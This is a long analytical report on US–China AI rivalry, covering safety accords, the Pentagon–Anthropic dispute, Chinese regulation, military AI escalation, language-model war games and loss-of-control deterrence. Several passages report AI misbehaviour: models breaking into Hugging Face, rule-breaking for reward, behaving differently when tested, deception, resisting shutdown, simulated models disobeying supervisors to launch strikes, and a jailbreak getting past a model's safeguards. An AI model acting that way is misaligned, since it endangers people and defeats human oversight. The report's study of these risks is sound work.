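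1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
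4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If a developer carried out all four steps properly, its executives would find it harder to run the company carelessly. They could still ignore a warning, but their board would probably hear about it.

But there is no penalty for breaking the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Gan's main objection is that the agreement sets no limit on speed. The signatories accepted that the government might turn the measures into law. Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility"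 for safety.

The rivalry with China may help explain why the accord is so weak. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But Vance presented the accord as part of a general preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). An administration with that preference might have chosen self-policing even without the rivalry.

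### The Pentagon's testing and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to about 45, saying this would save money and speed up weapons delivery. The order covered all weapons, and AI was not the stated reason, but it leaves fewer testers just as the Pentagon wants to buy far more autonomous systems.

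In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth told the department to treat military AI as a race and to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He also set up a board that could waive some internal requirements, including those for testing, and asked for the newest models within 30 days of public release. Some of this was overdue, since a 20-month-old model may be less reliable than its replacement. The public can't see which tests the board has waived, if any.

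The same memo told officials to add language permitting "any lawful use" to AI contracts, which led to a conflict with Anthropic. The company accepted most military work but refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

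The Pentagon reasonably argues that an elected government should decide how its army fights, within the law. A supplier that could object to an operation halfway through a war over Taiwan would be a problem. Anthropic answers that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible, and that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets alone.

When Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* notes that Washington normally applies that label to companies from hostile countries such as China. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI soon signed a contract for classified work, though Altman said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible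 for the use of force.

Anthropic sued in March, and that month Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the wider government ban. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the Pentagon's separate supply-chain risk designation, made under another law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). After the rulings, Anthropic was still barred from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that military contractors could use Claude only for work outside Pentagon contracts.

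In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government and had no basis to believe it would sabotage its models, Fortune reported. Axios expected the government to appeal. Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling the matter, has insisted that Anthropic is still a designated risk for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The ruling therefore hasn't restored the company's military business.

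The rivalry with China explains little of this dispute, because a government thinking mainly about China would have had good reason to keep a supplier whose models are among the best in the world. The dispute has probably affected safety practice more through domestic competition, since every AI company has now seen that a developer can refuse a military use and lose the contract to a rival within days.

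### China's rules and its companies' record

China has had binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and register its algorithm with the government before launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

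These rules require a lot of testing, but mostly for other dangers. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. They concern political and other forbidden content (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial misconduct (five), violations of personal rights (seven) and the reliability of specialised services (two). None covers a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. China's newer safety framework covers loss of control, but it is only guidance.

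Competition may have softened the Chinese rules as well. The first draft, in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve its quality, and exempted models that the public can't use. ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese companies were, but the government may also have loosened the rules to help revive a weak economy.

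Chinese companies have mainly made voluntary promises on the most severe risks. Z.ai signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which required it to publish a framework like those American developers have. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments covering safety testing and transparency.

Outside ratings suggest AI developers in both countries haven't done enough on safety. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. No company in either country scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superintelligence. The index rewards companies for publishing their policies, which puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage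 because they answer mainly to regulators.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is part of the US government and so has a stake in the result, but other researchers can repeat this kind of test because the model's weights are public. The test does not show why DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. The company may have hurried to catch up, or it may have focused on blocking political content that Chinese law punishes.

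Beijing's suspicion of American motives makes the problem harder to fix. Two days after Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state-backed Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Amodei had also called for keeping the chip controls, so the Global Times was partly right about what he wanted.

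### American rivals or Chinese ones?

Most of the evidence about company behaviour fits competition between American developers better than competition with China. OpenAI rushed GPT-4o when Google was about to present its own products. Amodei explained why six weeks was such a long delay by saying that American companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". Chinese models are about as close behind, but they take far less revenue from American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both shown that they can stop for weeks while China keeps going.

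The rivalry with China matters more when the proposal is a longer pause in AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects halting development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It instead proposes a slowdown under American laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Such laws would let each company slow down without losing ground to the others.

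Opponents of such a law can still ask what happens if China doesn't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls. That answer works for a delay of weeks or a few months, but less well for a delay of years, which would need China's cooperation.

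China's largest effect on American safety practice has probably been to discourage Congress from passing an AI safety law. This is hard to prove, because the industry's lobbying and Trump's dislike of regulation might have blocked such a law anyway.

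## How military AI could turn a crisis into a war

The Pentagon's leaders have told their staff to accept some risk from imperfect AI in exchange for speed. If such a system made a mistake in peacetime, there would be time to investigate, but in a confrontation between the United States and China, the other side might take the mistake for an attack. There is no known case of AI starting a war, so the evidence comes from accidents with older machines, reasoning about each step from a mistake to a war, and war games, many of them now played by language models.

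### What Stanislav Petrov did in 1983

On September 26, 1983, Soviet warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

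Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and officers above him might also have caught the error. But he stopped a false report near the start of the chain, using evidence that hadn't come from the satellites.

### Decisions too fast to check

An army that finds and hits targets faster than its enemy has an advantage, so both sides have a reason to cut steps that take time, including human review. Suppose a system proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one, which limits that officer to 12 an hour. The commander can assign four more officers, let 48 targets wait or shorten each check to one minute. The shorter check is tempting under fire, and a human still formally approves every strike, but with a fifth of the time to review it.

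A government might also give up control on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when backed by automated systems, because humans have less control over those systems.

The main weakness in the argument that AI could rush leaders into war is that only some decisions are urgent. A ship's crew has seconds to shoot down a missile, but a president can take hours or days to decide whether to bomb a Chinese airfield. Leaders face a similar rush only if they think that waiting will leave them unable to respond.

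### False warnings and wrong targets

Attacks are very rare, so most alarms are false even when the warning system is good. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 100, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real.

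But a crisis also brings jamming, unusual flights and missile tests. If these raise the false-alarm rate to one day in 20, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 91% to 17%. An officer can't tell which figure applies without knowing the wartime error rate, and nobody has data from a war between the United States and China to measure it.

Targeting systems make mistakes. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile.

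Governments can often keep such errors from leading to war. In 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, after intelligence officers picked the wrong building. Beijing rejected the explanation, but the dispute ended with apologies and compensation. It was probably easier to settle because the two countries weren't already fighting each other.

### Too much trust, or too little

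A human check on an AI is useful only if the human sometimes disagrees with it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officials who take advice from AI may come to follow it with little thought, leaving the AI in charge in practice.

One war game offers some evidence about how carefully experts weigh an AI weapon's reliability. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon against Chinese boats. They told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither made a detectable difference to the recommendations. A commander would want both to have a large effect, though with so few teams the study could have missed a small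 one.

People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the computers on the USS Vincennes correctly showed an aircraft climbing away from an Iranian airport, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship shot down the aircraft, an airliner with 290 people on board. Training officers to overrule the computer more often would not have prevented this mistake.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

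A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Its enemy then has little to gain by striking first, and its own leaders have less reason to launch in haste. China's second strike depends partly on hiding weapons on trucks and in a small fleet of submarines. AI could help find these weapons by searching satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound for patterns that human analysts would miss.

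Finding most of them isn't enough. If China had 100 mobile launchers and an attacker could destroy each with 90% probability, ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 38,000. At 99% that chance rises to 37%. Submarines are more exposed because there are fewer of them. With two at sea, a 90% success rate gives an 81% chance of sinking both. (These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If all the launchers hide in the same way, one detection method might find them all, and one good decoy might defeat it.)

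An attacker would also have to track all the targets at once and strike before they moved. There is no public evidence that either country can do this. But fear of such a strike could do harm long before one became possible. If Beijing thought its weapons were becoming visible, it might build more of them, send them out of their bases earlier in a crisis or prepare to launch as soon as it received warning of an attack. Launching on warning would leave very little time to catch a false alarm.

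### Hacks and accidents that look like attacks

Hackers need much the same access to spy on a network as to disable it. If Chinese technicians found American code in a network that carried orders to nuclear forces, they couldn't be sure whether it was meant for spying or for disabling the network.

AI agents could also break into a rival's systems without anyone ordering them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese satellite operator during a crisis, the US government would have had to persuade the Chinese government that a company's software had acted without orders.

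Payne built the risk of accidental escalation into a war game between language models. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the player intended, and only that player was told it was an accident. If the chance is 10% per action, ten actions have a 65% chance of causing at least one accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some players tried to use their own accidents to look more dangerous.

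The United States and China have each found the other's hackers in sensitive networks for years without going to war. An intrusion would probably start a war only if it hit something linked to nuclear weapons when leaders already expected an attack.

### From a misfire near Taiwan to the nuclear threshold

The opening of this scenario comes from Lamparth and colleagues' war game. The rest is an invented continuation that joins the routes together.

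1. An American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait meets a large number of small Chinese militia boats. The president authorises a new AI weapon, which misfires and kills Chinese crew members. If he had allowed it to pick out targets but not to fire, a sailor could have stopped the shot.
2. Washington calls the deaths an accident. In Beijing, software that tracks American forces reports that the carrier is preparing to attack. An analyst could point out that a ship expecting retaliation makes the same preparations, and officials could use the two governments' incident channel to ask.
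3. China sinks an American destroyer. American software lists the launchers and radars on the Chinese mainland that could support another attack. The president could still limit the response to forces at sea.
4. He approves strikes on the mainland. Some of the launchers carry the DF-26, a missile that can take a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and software that recognises the truck can't see which one is inside. A commander could remove these launchers from the list, but they might then fire at American ships.
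5. Chinese leaders watch nuclear-capable missiles being destroyed while an intrusion, perhaps only espionage, disrupts their warning network. They send their remaining mobile missiles into the countryside. American software flags this as preparation for a nuclear attack. The president could pause the strikes and see whether the movement stops.
6. A Chinese warning system reports incoming missiles. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders might think that the destruction of their arsenal had already begun. They could wait to see whether anything lands, if they trusted that enough of their weapons would survive.

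Nobody knows how likely each step is. If every step after the misfire had a 30% chance of following from the one before, about one misfire in 400 would lead to the last step. At 40%, it would be about one in 100. AI that made each step slightly more likely could therefore make the last step much more likely, while a single reliable safeguard could prevent it. The actual chances would probably rise with each step, because leaders who have just lost a ship are more willing to believe the next alarm.

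### What language models do in war games

In each simulation, Rivera and colleagues had one model run all eight fictional countries. For 14 turns, each representing a day, the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Five models played three scenarios ten times each, for 150 simulations in all. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

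Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26 in a scenario that began without any conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear attacks, and such attacks made up about 0.2% or less of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it," chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

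These models are now outdated, and their behaviour was easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model, running each setting ten times. Telling the model to consider de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut it by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict military use are premature. But an officer who wanted more aggressive advice could presumably make a model more escalatory just as easily.

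Payne's 2026 study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two nuclear powers, in 21 games with 329 turns. On each turn both players assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind designed for the battlefield. Each model played a side 14 times:

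| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because accidents in the game turned a less extreme choice into the most extreme one. No player made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions or surrender. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

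GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six turns as leader in open-ended games, but in all eight of its turns in games with a time limit. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more restrained than it was.

The game's rules explain part of this. The side that acts more aggressively gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory wins. This makes restraint a losing strategy almost by design, which weakens Payne's argument that GPT-5.2's early defeats support the theory that rivals exploit restraint.

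AI players were calmer when League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let them set their own aims in a border dispute and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They started a nuclear war only when that side was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goals or the free format led to the calmer play. Their result fits GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline, since in both cases holding back meant failing.

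The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used single questions instead of whole games. It gave eight American and Chinese models 9,514 prompts five times each, based on 151 scenarios written by experts. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an officer who asked twice could easily get two different recommendations.

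The language a model is used in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in a scenario where a nuclear launch always wins and the enemy can't retaliate. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max launched nearly every time in both languages. Touchent didn't test Chinese, so it's unknown whether American and Chinese officers would get different advice from the same model.

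Country names can have a similar effect. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians on its own side and kill 1,000 on the other. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China with otherwise identical wording. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this bias, so one model's behaviour is a poor guide even to that of other models from the same company.

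### How models compare with people

Lamparth and colleagues also had three GPT models play the carrier game, simulating 80 games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 roughly matched the experts' frequency on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon select targets more often.

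The models handled orders and personalities badly. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing (protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation, in that order) made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, though such traits would surely affect a real cabinet's decisions.

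*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer language models with graduate students in four exercises, including one on the United States, China and Taiwan. The models picked the same option as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Guessing would have matched 17 to 33% of the time, since each question had three to six options. Both students and models chose more severe actions as the exercises went on.

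This evidence suggests that models are poor substitutes for people, especially after the opening stage of a crisis, though it doesn't establish that models are always more warlike.

### Whether the games say anything about real command

Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that a language model can't play as a person does because it has no life to lose, holds no grudges and doesn't forget as people do. Professional war games are also meant to show how players reach decisions, so the final result may be the least useful part.

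In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no war game using language models should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One of Matlin's concerns is that the model judging the players' moves may itself cause the escalation. This could apply to Rivera and colleagues' study, in which GPT-3.5 described the consequences of every country's actions, whichever model was playing the countries.

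League and Dawson reply that games with human players have serious faults too. Organisers can run only a few games and cannot control for differences between players, and people are more eager to act in a game than they would be in reality. AI players can repeat the same crisis many times with one detail changed. Officers are also likely to consult AI in a real crisis, so a game that includes it may better reflect how they will decide.

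Both sides have a point. The games are good at exposing faults, such as GPT-5.2's response to deadlines, and Matlin supports using them that way. But they can't show how likely a nuclear war is. Nuclear use ranged from under 2% of answers to 95% of games depending on the design, so these rates reflect the tests more than any future crisis.

### How AI could steady a crisis

Better information has calmed a crisis before. In October 1962, photographs from American spy planes revealed Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were all ready to fire, which gave President Kennedy several days to consider alternatives to an immediate attack. AI might also give leaders more time. A system that compared satellite data with radar and the position of the sun might have filtered out the 1983 alarm before it reached Petrov. In the Taiwan scenario, an AI system might help Beijing see that the carrier was only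 defending itself.

Elbaum and Panter add that models can read far more than human staff and suggest options without human emotion. Some evidence suggests that models can also help rivals cooperate. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short dilemmas, some about military escalation, and found that the models missed the best joint outcome 39% of the time. Mediation was the most effective remedy the researchers tried.

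However, the sensors that could reassure Beijing about a carrier could also find Beijing's missiles. Good data can also lead to wrong predictions. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had threatened but held back for many turns, so Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that speed and lack of emotion can be weaknesses, because leaders may need to slow down and imagine the other side's fear. AI seems most likely to help when it is used to check alarms and look for innocent explanations, and least likely when it is used to recommend the next strike.

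### What human control can mean

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. For other weapons, "human control" can describe very different arrangements:

- A person approves each attack. This is the strictest version, but it means little if the person has only seconds to decide.
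- The system acts alone unless a person stops it. This suits missile defence, but a distracted operator can miss the moment.
- A person sets the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance, and the system then chooses what to attack. The limits may no longer make sense if the situation changes.

US and Chinese policies both leave room for weapons that fire without human approval of each shot. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve every shot. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China applied the term "unacceptable" only to weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition, even if its operators rarely used the switch.

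Humans must also be able to stop a military AI system reliably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. It would be safer to make a launch physically impossible without human action than to rely on the model to obey.

Human control over the final decision isn't enough if AI has shaped everything the decision-maker sees. A president could personally order a nuclear strike because three reports agreed, without knowing that all three came from the same faulty model. Petrov could reject the computer's warning because he had separate evidence, a few minutes to think and the authority to report a false alarm. Armies could test whether their officers could do the same by planting errors in the AI's advice during exercises and counting how many the officers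 catch.

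## Loss of control, and deterrence by threat of sabotage

People can control AI-run weapons only if the AI obeys when they overrule it. A superintelligence, in the original sense of an AI far smarter than any human, might not obey, and the country that built it would then be in as much danger as the rival it had beaten. Some strategists expect states that fear losing control of an AI, or fear a rival's victory, to sabotage each other's AI projects. They hope the threat of sabotage could stop a race before anyone wins.

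### How a winner could lose control

Developers don't write goals directly into a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, they reward results they like, which strengthens whatever produced those results. But the reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training, so a model may act differently in a new situation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that tests may miss this because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

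A model with the wrong goal could be dangerous without being hostile to people. More resources help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so a capable one has a reason to gather power and resist correction. Trying to switch off a superintelligence might fail if it had copied itself to other computers or persuaded people to leave it on. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

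### Rule-breaking and deception in current models

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company and the research group METR investigated. Rendall and colleagues cite the resulting reports, along with an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them earn reward.

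A model that breaks rules to earn reward isn't necessarily seeking power, but a more capable model with the same fault could do much more damage before anyone noticed.

Good behaviour wouldn't prove that a model was safe either. Rendall and colleagues cite examples of deception by current systems. They also worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence will always work.

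### Why the estimates differ

Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. People might catch such a system in time, so the chance of catastrophe is a separate question. Estimates of that chance range from about 5%, the low end of the survey medians, to near certainty, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

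The political scientist James Fearon, one of the sceptics, asks in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Sceptics also point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would slow an AI's effect on the world. A more hopeful group thinks a superintelligence might work out sound moral values and follow them.

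Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were dangerous even before modern medicine, when they were hard to conceive of, and that a machine could know what is right without acting on it. Slow factories are a better reason for doubt, but they limit how quickly an AI could build things, not whether it would obey. These arguments don't settle the probability, but they make it hard to defend a figure near zero or near certainty.

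### The trap in the case for racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and put survival first. It argues that if both are true, a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit.

If American superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Washington could avoid that danger in three situations, and none of them helps the case for racing:

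- Beijing doesn't understand what is coming. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- Washington hides the project. This would be very difficult, given the electricity, chips and people involved.
- Beijing thinks it might win. The race is then too close to leave time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar bind. If China can steal the research, it keeps up, and if it can't, an attack looks more attractive.

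If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, the risk from losing control of it is also greater. A system that could defeat any army could defeat its maker's army too. It would probably have to arrive very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a superintelligence that obeyed would give enormous power to the few people giving it orders, who could use that power against their fellow citizens.

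Rendall and colleagues group the dangers slightly differently, as losing the race, causing a war and losing control of AI. They also criticise a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China wouldn't attack first, that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and that it would care enough about safety to use the lead that way.

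Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one. Washington considers that outcome equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival would accept the 10% risk of losing control to avoid the 20% risk from China. An agreement that lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse that choice.

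If both countries race on these terms, each with an even chance of finishing first, each faces a 55% chance of disaster, made up of a 50% chance that its rival wins and a 5% chance that it wins but loses control. Both would be far safer if neither raced, but fear can still drive each of them to race. A country that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too, since holding back would make disaster certain.

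How much the two countries need to trust each other is less clear than Katzke and Futerman suggest. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But the payoffs are invented, and in the stag hunt from the LessWrong post the threshold was 44%, or 71% when losing was much worse. So an agreement could survive imperfect verification, but how imperfect depends on how much each government fears losing.

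The argument is strongest against a government programme to build superintelligence first, because supporters of such a programme accept both assumptions. It is weaker against a country that races for economic growth or better hacking tools. It is also about races between states, although in America companies are ahead of the government. Rendall and colleagues think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but leave them unprepared for loss of control.

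The assumption that the leading country would gain a decisive advantage could also be wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the country would have to reduce the harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. Fearon expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. If so, countries would lose their main military reason to race, and their rivals would lose the main reason to attack them for racing. But a frightened government might not believe this, and might still race or attack.

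### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival sought AI dominance. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back because its rivals could sabotage its project.

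A state would have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. It could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, and it would leave humans with little oversight of what the AIs were building.

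States could respond in steps of increasing severity:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage that slows the project.
3. Open cyberattacks on it.
4. Physical attacks on the data centres.
5. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the threats are serious.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so most of their proposals are meant to make the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which kinds of project they would attack. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and avoid hardening them so much that only a missile could stop the work. They would also develop inspections, so that no state attacked a data centre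 that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope that deterrence would hold off a dangerous project for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement.

### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two forms of deterrence on seven points in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

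| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear launch | A level of AI progress that nobody has defined |
| Warning | Sensors can see missiles coming | Rivals may miss or misjudge progress |
| Attribution | Usually clear | An attacker could hide its identity |
| Ability to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unclear against advanced AI |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
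| Control | Warheads can't launch themselves | An AI might act on its own |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Few governments think this way yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. It therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage.

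This is a good answer on retaliation and attribution, but it makes early warning much more important. A country that notices a rival's superintelligence too late may have no way to respond, whereas one that misses a missile launch can still hit back with its submarines.

In Tan's equations, those surviving weapons greatly raise the prize needed to justify a first strike. Suppose the attacker loses 10 by carrying out the strike and another 500 if the enemy retaliates with nuclear weapons. If the strike has an 80% chance of disarming the enemy, it is worthwhile only for a prize above 137.5. If the chance is 10%, the prize must exceed 4,600. Tan assumes that a country beaten to AGI has no comparable way to punish the winner.

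### Seeing what a rival is building

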